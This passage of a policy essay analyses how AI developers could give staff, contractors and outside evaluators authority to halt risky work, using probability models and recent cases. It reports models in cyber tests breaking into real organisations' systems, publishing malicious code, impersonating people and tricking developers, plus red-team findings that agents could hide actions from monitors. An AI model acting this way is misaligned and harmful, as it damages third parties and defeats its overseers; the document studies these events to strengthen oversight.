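If each informed person has a 5% chance of making a call, a danger known to only five people would probably pass without one. Informing a few dozen people makes a call much more likely, even though each of them is very likely to keep quiet. The 5% is an invented figure, and the result is sensitive to it. If each person had a 1% chance of calling, 40 people would produce a call only about a third of the time.

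Suppose the company gives the other 3,960 employees the authority to stop the release but does not show them the result. The chance of a call about that result is still 87%, because nobody can call over something they don't know about. The wider authority could still be useful for other problems, since these employees might call over a skipped test or a missing safeguard.

The formula is too optimistic because colleagues don't make up their minds independently. The 40 people probably read the same report and trust the same senior scientist. At Richmond, about 40 people gathered around the leaking pipe. Many of them had doubts, but nobody used the authority to stop the work.

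Suppose instead that half the time, a respected manager has already told all 40 that the result is harmless, and nobody calls. The other half of the time, nobody has reassured them, and each has a 10% chance of calling. Each person's average chance of calling is still 5%, but the chance of at least one call falls from 87% to about 49%. Informing more people under the same manager could never raise it above 50%. If all 40 shared one opinion, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single person.

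It matters who the informed people are as well as how many there are. Ten people from different teams, with different managers and deadlines, may be a better safeguard than 30 more from the group that built the model. The company could also ask people to write down their view of a result before they meet to discuss it. This would take almost no time, and a reviewer could later see whether anyone had been worried before colleagues reassured them at the meeting.

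### Ways to inform staff, and what each would cost in security

The simplest remedy is for the safety team to give every employee a one-page summary in plain language before each major decision. It would cover what the model can do, which safeguards are unfinished and what the testers are unsure about. The company should assume that a page with 4,000 readers will leak. The safety team would therefore have to leave out attack methods, unfixed software flaws and training details, and even then a competitor could learn how far the model had progressed.

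A summary can also falsely reassure everyone at once, as in the last example. The company could reduce that risk by letting any tester who disagrees with the summary add a paragraph in their own words.

An automatic notice would be shorter and faster. When a result crossed a preset threshold, staff would get a message naming the model, the threshold and the date of the next decision. Nobody could delay it while looking for a more favourable interpretation. This works best for numerical thresholds, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic as unusual in relying heavily on them. Where the threshold is a matter of judgement, the notice could go out when a formal review begins, or when an alert has gone unexplained for 30 minutes.

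The notice contains little detail, but anyone who intercepts it learns that the company has a dangerous model and may not yet have finished protecting it. As a compromise, the company could send the full notice to people who work on the model and tell everyone else only that a review has begun.

Cleared staff representatives could see far more. Employees might elect 20 people from different teams, who would read the full results under a confidentiality agreement, much as refinery workers in California can see trade secrets. At the invented developer, this would raise the number of informed people from 40 to 60 and, by the simple formula, the chance of a call from 87% to about 95%. The gain could be larger when the original 40 all defer to their manager. If the 20 representatives judged independently and each had the same 5% chance of calling, there would still be a 64% chance that at least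 one of them called.

Letting 20 more people read the results would give a thief 20 more people to trick, bribe or threaten. The company could reduce that risk by removing any laboratory steps or working attack code, and by having them read the results in a secure room without taking copies. Without time away from their normal jobs and someone to explain the tests, they couldn't interpret the results.

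The fourth remedy is to give every employee the right to ask whether a required test was done. An employee could ask, for example, whether the cyber evaluation was complete or whether monitoring was running, and would get a yes or no with a date. If no answer came within a working day, the lack of an answer could justify a hold. This would have helped the two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring, provided that a rule had required monitoring.

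Such answers reveal much less than test results, so this option probably poses the least security risk of the four. But "no, the monitoring is off" would be very useful to an intruder, so the company should send the answer only to the person who asked, keep a record of questions, and fix the gap quickly.

None of these would have fully solved the problem at OpenAI in June, when different groups knew different parts of what was happening. For that, a company needs a shared log where staff record strange behaviour, however minor it seems. With such a log, an on-call responder could have searched for "message board" on 27 June and found the entry from May. The log would also be a list of the company's weaknesses, so it should be stored on machines that no model under test can reach, and staff should be able to add entries without being able to read the whole log.

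## How many people should be able to call a stop

At the hypothetical developer, the 3,960 employees who never see the decisive test result can't call a stop over it, but any of them could call one by mistake. Giving them all the authority could therefore cause more stops than the company can tolerate. It could also cause too few, because each person in a large group may leave the decision to someone else.

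### More holders mean more false calls

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The example shows what can go wrong when any member of a group can act alone. All the scientists mean well, but some overestimate the value of publishing and others underestimate it, and the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. The larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be above the truth. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

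In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of an action plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action does some harm, with a true value of −1, one person alone would wrongly think it beneficial about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

Vetoes cause the same problem in reverse. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, so the one with the lowest opinion of it decides whether to block it. Stop-work authority is also a veto, so a safe release would stop whenever any one holder wrongly thought it was dangerous, even if nobody was biased or selfish.

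In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how organisations combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve a project. In a *polyarchy*, any one evaluator can approve it. Suppose, for illustration, that two evaluators each independently approve 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If both must approve, the organisation accepts 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad ones. If either can approve, it accepts 99% of the good ones and 36% of the bad. Requiring more approvals keeps out more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

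Giving 4,000 people a veto resembles a hierarchy in which 4,000 levels must each approve a project. However, the evaluators in a hierarchy examine each project, while most of the 4,000 would let a release go ahead without examining it. Their silence is therefore very weak evidence that the release is safe, but any of them could still stop it over a rumour.

Suppose each holder has a probability of 0.001 of wrongly objecting to a safe release. The chance of at least one false call is then:

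40 holders: 1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 4%

4,000 holders: 1 − 0.999^4,000 ≈ 98%

With 4,000 holders, the company should expect an average of four false calls for each safe release. The probability of 0.001 is purely illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that one holder wrongly objects | At least one false call, 40 holders | At least one false call, 4,000 holders | Average false calls, 4,000 holders |
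|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.4% | 33% | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 4% | 98% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 33% | Almost 100% | 40 |

These percentages assume that people make mistakes independently. In practice, a misleading message in the staff chat might prompt 40 calls about one release, and the next nine releases might get none. The average would still be four calls per release. But if all 40 calls concern the same message, the company can answer them with one hold and one review.

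A company might try to prevent false calls by requiring two people to object. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) examined this kind of choice in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, looking for the best size of a deciding group and the best level of agreement to require. At the invented developer, a two-person rule would do little good. With 4,000 people holding the authority, the chance of at least two false calls about a safe release is still 91%. If 40 people see a truly dangerous result and each has a 5% chance of calling a stop, the rule lowers the chance of a stop from 87% to 60%.

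Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people correct for the unilateralist's curse themselves. Before objecting, an employee with the authority to call a stop would ask how much weight her evidence deserves if everyone else thinks the release is safe. In one version of their model, a person in a group of four should act only if their own estimate is at least one standard deviation past the point where they would act if no one else could.

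An AI developer should be wary of teaching this to its staff. The correction makes sense only for colleagues who have looked at the same evidence, and an engineer who imagined 3,999 people disagreeing with her would almost never call a stop. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that their advice would make things worse in a group already too reluctant to act alone, and the refinery and oilfield surveys suggest that many workers are too reluctant.

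*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history may not support a general rule against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them would presumably have opposed it. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies partly on this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually done more good than harm. But people tend to remember the successes, and Ellsberg's case involved releasing information, which is quite different from blocking a colleague's work.

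### Each holder may wait for someone else

A danger that many people notice can go unreported because each expects another to report it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game in which one volunteer is enough to protect the whole group. Anyone who volunteers loses *c*, and if nobody does, each person loses a larger amount, *b*. For an engineer, *c* might be an awkward meeting with an annoyed manager, and *b* might be the harm she expects to suffer if the danger is real and nobody stops the work.

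Everyone would prefer someone else to call. If the *N* people in the group can't coordinate, the game has a solution in which each of them calls with the same probability, *p*. At that probability, calling and waiting must be equally attractive. A caller pays *c* for certain. Someone who waits loses *b* only if the other *N* − 1 people wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives:

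c = b × (1 − p)^(N−1)

The chance that all *N* people wait is therefore:

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If calling costs a tenth as much as the loss, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

| People who see the danger | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.06% | Almost 10% |

The ratio of 0.1 is illustrative too. In this game a larger group is slightly more likely to stay silent. For any given person, the chance that everyone else waits is 10% whatever the group's size, but that person is also more likely to wait in a larger group. The chance of silence never rises above c/b, which is 10% here. Most of the increase occurs by the time the group reaches ten people, and going from 40 to 4,000 adds less than one percentage point. If the company could reduce the burden of calling to a hundredth of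 the loss, the chance of silence would never exceed 1%. Making calls less unpleasant would therefore achieve much more than restricting who can make them.

Early experiments showed that people hold back when there are other bystanders. In one described in IRMI's commentary, 70% of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, but only about 40% did when others were present. In another, by the psychologists Darley and Latané, participants were less likely to report a staged seizure if they thought more people had witnessed it. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, points out that each group in the seizure experiment had only one real participant, and the rest were assistants. The experiment therefore couldn't show how often a real group would fail to report the emergency.

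In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested whole groups playing for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer at all. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices, which matters more in a large group because more people might volunteer unexpectedly and only one is needed.

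Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people each make a single decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received €10, but each volunteer paid €5 or €8. When volunteering cost €5, the theory predicts that fewer than 1% of people in a group of 100 would volunteer and that about half of such groups would have no volunteer, but 21% of people volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer at either cost, while only 41% of the groups of three did when volunteering cost €8.

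These results make it less likely that giving many people the authority to call a stop would by itself keep them silent. They are less reassuring about a real workplace, because only four groups had more than 15 people, and the participants risked only a few euros, knew exactly what was at stake and had no manager to contradict. At Richmond, about 40 people had much more to lose, and the danger was uncertain.

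Even when someone does eventually act, waiting for others to go first can delay the stop. Kopányi-Peuker reviews an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer came forward only in the last moments. People watching a model probe an outside system would have no fixed deadline, so they wouldn't know when to stop waiting for each other.

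Diekmann's game also has solutions in which the same person always volunteers and everyone else relies on them. A company can arrange this by making one person on each shift responsible for calling a stop if anything looks wrong. The others should keep the authority to call one too, since that person may be asleep, mistaken or talking to someone else when the alert arrives.

### What a short hold changes

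A 98% chance of a false call matters much less if the call costs the company an afternoon. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder when people can undo an action, though they may waste resources undoing it. Suppose that each of the four false calls at the invented developer holds the release for four hours, and that none of the holds overlap:

4 false calls × 4 hours = 16 hours per release

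Suppose also that a reviewer wrongly upholds 5% of false calls:

4 false calls × 0.05 = 0.2 lasting false stops per release

The company would wrongly halt about one release in five for longer than a hold lasts. If a single objector could stop a release indefinitely, almost every safe release would be at risk of being stopped. These inputs are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with figures from its own records once it has some.

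If the calls instead stopped a training run whose chips cost $200,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, 16 hours would cost $3.2 million. That is a lot of money, but AI companies already spend heavily on safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors. Short holds are also technically realistic, since OpenAI can now halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

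The reviewer can make the opposite mistake and clear a dangerous release. If there is an 87% chance that someone calls a stop over a real danger, but the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real danger in five, the chance of a lasting stop falls to about 70%. Adding a reviewer trades one kind of error for another, as does adding a level to Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy.

Many false calls would make this mistake more likely. If one release in 20 is dangerous, the 19 safe ones would prompt an average of 76 false calls, and the dangerous one would prompt about two real calls from the 40 people who had seen the evidence. Only about one call in 39 would be justified, and a reviewer who had dismissed dozens in a row might spend only five minutes on the next one. The company could reduce this risk by rotating reviewers and by occasionally testing whether they still recognise a realistic invented danger.

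### Sabotage, disputes and lost time

Offshore companies seem to have worried little about misuse. Ken Hurwitz, an energy lawyer, noted that several companies commented on the US government's proposed offshore rule but none raised workplace disruption or misuse by disgruntled employees. He concluded that the industry had accepted stop-work authority. The comments are useful evidence of what companies feared, but they were brief, mostly dealt with details of the proposal, and don't measure how often workers abused the authority.

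An AI developer also has reasons to expect more trouble than an offshore operator. An invented worry about a model's behaviour could take days to disprove, whereas an invented gas leak is easy to expose on the spot. A rival or a foreign government could have an interest in causing a stop at an AI company, because it might delay a product worth billions of dollars rather than a single task. Many AI researchers also have serious doubts about the pace of their industry, while offshore crews rarely disagree about whether their employer should be drilling at all.

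*Sabotage* is the most alarming possibility. Among 4,000 employees, one might be working for someone else or want to hurt the company. A limit on the first hold, which Hastings-Woodhouse also favours, prevents a single call from doing lasting damage, but someone could still make repeated calls. Stopping the same run for four hours every day would take away a sixth of its time. The company should therefore refuse a second hold based on evidence that a reviewer has already considered, unless something has changed.

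A saboteur could call a stop to weaken the company's defences, for example by halting a security repair or switching off monitoring, so stops of this kind should require a review first. Calling a stop on other work is a rather ineffective way to do harm, because the company knows who called it and when. An engineer with access to the code could do more harm by quietly introducing a fault.

Disputes over strategy or ethics will probably be more common than sabotage. The July open letter from AI company employees had 1,224 signatures by the day after its release (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It warned of capabilities growing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Someone who believes this could sincerely regard every frontier training run as dangerous.

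The signatories don't appear to plan to halt their own employers' work. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. But a few determined objectors would be enough to upset the earlier calculation. If 20 of the 4,000 employees at the invented developer opposed every release on principle, each release would face 20 calls to stop even if nobody made an honest mistake about the model.

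A policy can deal with this by limiting holds to problems with a particular piece of work. An employee could call a hold because the filter for biology questions isn't running, but not because they think the company shouldn't be building models like this one. A four-hour review can't settle that objection, even if the person is sincere or correct. The same goes for an objection to a military customer or to the company's plans for its next model.

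People with those objections need somewhere else to take them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a *dissent channel* based partly on a process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three experts, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, tries to resolve the disagreement. The objector can stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and can appeal the decision. Work would continue in the meantime, so the company would have to prevent both employees and managers from sending urgent dangers through this slower channel.

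Some cases will always be hard to classify. An engineer who thinks the whole testing programme is inadequate might object that a model is about to enter internal use with too little testing. If the safety framework requires a test that nobody has done, she has grounds for a hold. If the company did every required test and she thinks the requirements are too weak, she should use the dissent channel. When it is unclear which applies, the company should allow the hold, since the reviewers can settle the question in a few hours.

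*Lack of expertise* is a more ordinary problem. An accountant who hears that a model "tried to escape" may not know that it did so in an exercise designed to elicit that behavior, so she is more likely than a safety researcher to misread the situation. She would be the wrong person to decide whether the model should ever be released, but she needs much less expertise to call a hold, because she only has to report something specific and someone else then decides what it means. Inexperienced people may also call holds too rarely. IRMI lists both little or no expertise in the task and fear of ridicule for misreading it as reasons that workers don't intervene.

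*Lost ground to rivals* is the objection executives are likely to take most seriously. Deciding whether to pause is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down, but any developer that slows down alone loses. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem with pauses in general. Two of its staff wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

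The objection is weak for a 16-hour delay, as it is for a single one-hour hold, because 16 hours is less than 2% of Anthropic's six-week postponement. The total could still be significant if employees can stop every kind of work. If the developer had 50 runs, tests and releases a year, and each had four false calls, the holds would add up to 800 hours, or nearly five weeks. Much of that time would not delay the company as a whole, because other teams would keep working and many of the stopped jobs could catch up. A developer should count only the hours that postponed a launch or a major training run, which could be far fewer.

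### Four ways to give out the authority

A company could reduce the number of false calls by restricting the authority to a narrower group, or it could let everyone call a stop and limit what each call does. The table compares four designs at the invented developer. In the first three, one person with the authority can impose a lasting halt. In the fourth, any employee can impose a four-hour hold, and a small group of reviewers decides whether to extend it.

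The figures are based on illustrative assumptions. Of the 4,000 employees, 1,500 are technical staff, including all 40 who see the decisive test result. The trained group has 100 members, ten of whom see the result. As before, each holder has a 0.1% chance of objecting to a safe release, and each informed holder has a 5% chance of calling a stop to a dangerous one. The reviewers uphold 5% of false calls and dismiss 20% of real dangers.

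| Who holds the authority | Average false calls per safe release | Average lasting false halts per safe release | Chance of a call about the dangerous result | Chance of a lasting halt to the dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 4 | 87% | 87% |
| All technical staff | 1.5 | 1.5 | 87% | 87% |
| A trained group | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone for a hold, a few for a lasting halt | 4 | 0.2 | 87% | 70% |

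Letting every employee call a stop is the simplest rule to explain, and nobody has to check whether a caller is entitled to call one. But the rule is unworkable if each stop can last indefinitely, because executives would soon ignore the stops or abolish the policy.

Giving the authority to **all technical staff** would catch the dangerous result just as often, because everyone who saw it is in the group. It would miss some other warning signs, such as a skipped test that only a project manager has noticed. The company would also have to decide who counts as technical, and someone in security or policy might have to look up their status before calling a stop. Even with 1,500 people able to call one, the average of 1.5 lasting false halts is far too high.

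**A trained group** would make few mistakes, and the company could give its members time and access to study the results. Norway offers a precedent, since its law gives stop-work authority to safety representatives, according to Hurwitz. But 30 of the 40 people who see the danger couldn't stop the work themselves. They would have to persuade a member of the group, much as a worker at a California refinery has to persuade the operator. If training made the ten members who see the danger twice as likely to call a stop, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 40% to 65%, still well below the chance with the wider groups.

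**Everyone for a hold, a few for a lasting halt** does best on these figures if the company can tolerate the short delays. It has nearly as few lasting false halts as the trained group and is much more likely to stop the dangerous release. It also addresses the unilateralist's curse for lasting halts, where mistakes do more harm, because the most pessimistic employee can delay a release but not block it alone.

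That advantage depends on the reviewers. If they all answer to the executive who wants the release and clear every call within minutes, the 70% in the last column will fall towards zero and staff will learn that calling is pointless. A company that can't find independent reviewers would do better with a trained group whose members can impose a lasting halt themselves. Even a company with independent reviewers should train a smaller group and put one member on duty for each major run, so a worried employee knows who to ask and no one assumes somebody else is watching.

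## Contractors, red-teamers, outside evaluators and data workers

Outside firms do some of the riskiest work on AI models, so an employee on duty for every major run may still be in the wrong place to stop it. Offshore drilling also depends on outsiders, so its stop-work rule covers contractors as well as the operator's staff. Of the 126 people aboard the Deepwater Horizon when it exploded, only seven worked for BP, the operator, so a rule for the operator's employees alone would have left out 94% of the people on board. Transocean, which hired the rig out to BP, employed 79. Most of the others came from specialist firms such as Halliburton, which cemented the well, and M-I SWACO, which looked after the drilling fluid. All 11 people who died worked for contractors.

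Contract workers can lose their income without a formal dismissal. In the British North Sea, an operator can tell a contracting company that a worker is "not required back", meaning the company should not send that person again. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, heard evidence that workers feared for their jobs if they raised safety problems. Such testimony doesn't show how often operators punished anyone, but a worker who has heard of one case may decide to keep quiet.

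Contractors do sometimes speak up. Workers in the RAD Group's survey reported stepping in over some of the unsafe acts they saw, and most of these workers came from service companies that operators hire. The survey can't show whether the operators' own staff would have stepped in more often.

### Contract engineers and testing firms

A contract engineer may maintain a developer's servers or build the environments in which its models train. If she works in the developer's office and reads the same logs as its staff, she is about as likely as they are to notice a strange connection. She may even be able to end a run. But her agency wants to keep its contract, so it has a reason to replace her if she annoys the client. The simplest policy is to give her the same authority to stop work as the employees she works with.

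Testing firms work at a greater distance. Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023, hosts security tests for several of the largest developers. In a typical test it tells a model to carry out a cyberattack and assures it that the surroundings are safe. Its staff of roughly 45 help to run these tests over days or weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

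In 2026 some of Irregular's test machines had live internet access by mistake, and models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Four of the six runs reached the same company's database, which held several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online.

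Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company noticed the connection until July, about three months after the earliest incidents.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case on 4 August, and Meta confirmed one the same week. Google's case did not become public until September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular then confirmed that all four cases had the same cause. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reported that Meta had learned of its case from Irregular.

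| Developer | What its model entered | How the developer found out | Who stopped the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations' systems, from April onwards | Its own review of test records | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July |
| OpenAI | A real website with the same name as the fictional target | Irregular told it on 29 July | Irregular paused the evaluations |
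| Meta | An outside company's service | Irregular told it | Unclear |
| Google | Three companies' systems, in May | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | Unclear |

Irregular could therefore stop a test, at least as a company. It is unclear whether one of its engineers could have done so without asking a manager or the client. Nobody at the firm seems to have known, while the break-ins were happening, that there was a reason to stop.

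To publish its software package, the model needed an email account, and it looked for a phone number and then for money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. An engineer following the log might have ended the test before the package went online. The company now says that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A testing firm that gives its staff the authority to end tests should also make sure that one of them watches each test as it runs.

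The warning also took six days to reach OpenAI. Anthropic stopped its tests on a Thursday and told Irregular the following Monday, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. The other developers' tests may have finished by then, but any still running could have stayed online for those six days. A contract could require a developer that finds a fault in a supplier's equipment to report it the same day. The supplier would then pause every client's tests on that equipment, without having to reveal which client had found the fault.

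A firm of 45 people with a few enormous clients has a lot to lose by interrupting their work. StartupCafe reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are still working with Irregular, but the danger Irregular reported was real. A client might be less patient with a firm that stopped a two-week test over a false alarm, so the contract should require payment for stopped tests as well as finished ones.

Clients can't rely entirely on a testing firm's own account of a stop. In August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. If Irregular told all four developers in late July, it already knew about Google when it declined to answer. It may have kept quiet to protect a client's confidentiality. A critic of the firm's later account complained to The Record that "nothing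 in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The developer and the testing firm should each keep a record of every stop, so that neither controls the only copy.

OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and "stop conditions" with outside testers. A useful condition would let anyone running a test end it as soon as the model reaches something outside the agreed boundary, without first checking whether the model did any harm.

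### Red-teamers

A policy for employees would already cover red-teamers on staff. An outside red-teamer might be a biologist who spends two weeks trying to get a model, perhaps without its normal safeguards, to help with a weapon. She sees what the model will do before customers can use it, but she may not know when the company plans to release it or what the other testers have found.

An outside red-teamer can end her own session at any time. If she is testing an agent that operates other software, ending the session could prevent harm, so she needs a reliable way to shut the agent down. But if the model has just given her a workable answer about a weapon, ending the session doesn't make the model safer. Someone inside the company has to fix the model or delay its release, and her usual contact may be the person who runs the testing programme and has a deadline to meet.

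Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022. He said in November 2023 on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, that the early model readily helped with harmful requests and that the safeguards on a version with safety measures were easy to get around. By his account, he was unsatisfied with his contacts' response, so he discussed the problem with people outside the project and then approached an OpenAI board member, who had not yet tried the model. OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme for talking about it.

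This is only Labenz's account, and OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep an unreleased model secret. OpenAI also kept working on GPT-4 for months before release, so his early findings don't show that the finished product was dangerous. But he lost his access after trying to reach someone with more power to act. A red-teamer's contract should name a person outside the testing programme whom they can contact, and state that doing so never breaches confidentiality.

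Some red-teamers test the company's defences rather than a model. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, in the tests that revealed a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. Stopping such a test would not help, because the flaw affects every agent the system is meant to monitor. The tester has to reach someone who can restrict the agents while the company repairs the monitoring.

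### Outside evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has shown that an outside evaluator can stop its own work quickly. On 25 July 2026 it began a cyber evaluation and gave the models internet access so they could download tools. Models from two developers went beyond the exercise in 19 incidents. In some of them, Martin reports, Anthropic's Mythos 5 posed online as people who didn't exist, added harmful code to a real software project and tried to trick the project's developers by email.

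The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. It evidently didn't need OpenAI's permission to stop. It was also in a better position than a private testing firm, because it doesn't depend on developers for its income. But the evaluation had been running for three days before anyone noticed, and OpenAI didn't hear about the incident until 3 August, so it could do little in the meantime about similar tests of its own.

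The institute controlled the test but not what the developers did with the same models elsewhere. Embedded evaluators are supposed to see more of that. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give independent teams "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the idea and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow.

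#### What Anthropic agreed

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* compares their access with that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

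Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and evaluators at the lowest investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could do more to stop dangerous work than the laptops do, because an engineer whose manager has dismissed a concern can take it to someone who doesn't answer to that manager and is free to publish.

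But publishing takes a long time. METR posted its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. If an evaluator notices that an agent is escaping its test environment, the company needs to know within minutes.

#### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms are much narrower than Altman's promise suggested:

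- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. A wider study of its monitoring is still under discussion.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
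- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

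OpenAI also controls whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Nobody from the four organisations can read the company's internal chat, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects the relationships to deepen and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

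Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

A worried OpenAI engineer would therefore find it harder to bypass her manager through these assessors than an Anthropic engineer would through METR. Under the approved-list rule, OpenAI would learn that she had contacted an assessor before she had properly explained the problem.

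#### Whether evaluators should have the power to halt work

Neither company's published terms give evaluators any power to halt the developer's work. One reasonable argument for withholding that power is that evaluators who had it would have to check their own decisions, which auditors try to avoid. An evaluator reporting on how the company handled a danger would also be reporting on whether she should have stopped the training run sooner. And the company might treat her silence as approval, much as Tosco's managers pointed to workers who had not stopped a job.

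The power could also make evaluators more timid. Developers choose who assesses them, so an evaluator may hesitate to call an expensive stop if she expects her organisation to lose access as a result. She may then write a milder report to justify having done nothing. The problem would be worse for an evaluator with other business at stake. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant commercial business with the developer.

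But an evaluator who stays silent isn't neutral either. If she sees an agent entering a hospital's computers and only takes notes, her report will be independent, but she will have done nothing to protect the hospital. A visitor to a building site can shout for a crane to stop without becoming responsible for running the site. The argument against letting evaluators halt work is much stronger for slower decisions, such as whether to release a model or restart a run, because those depend on the judgements the evaluator is there to assess.

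Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. An examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR and Apollo don't report to an agency with that power, so if they find something urgent, they depend on the developer to act.

A company could avoid much of the difficulty by agreeing in advance on a short list of events that require a hold, such as an unauthorised connection to an outside system or monitoring that has stopped working. The evaluator only has to report one of these events, and the developer's point of contact must then pause the affected work. Someone else decides when work resumes, and a different assessor reviews the episode if it becomes important. For a danger that isn't on the list, the evaluator would need a quick way to reach a senior person outside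 the project, and the right to publish how that person responded.

### Data workers

Data workers may read more of a model's answers in a week than its senior engineers do. They compare responses, write better ones and label harmful material so that a model can learn to avoid it. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed people who rated Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. One said that raters weren't especially surprised when absurd advice appeared in Google's search summaries, because they had already seen plenty of strange answers that never reached the public.

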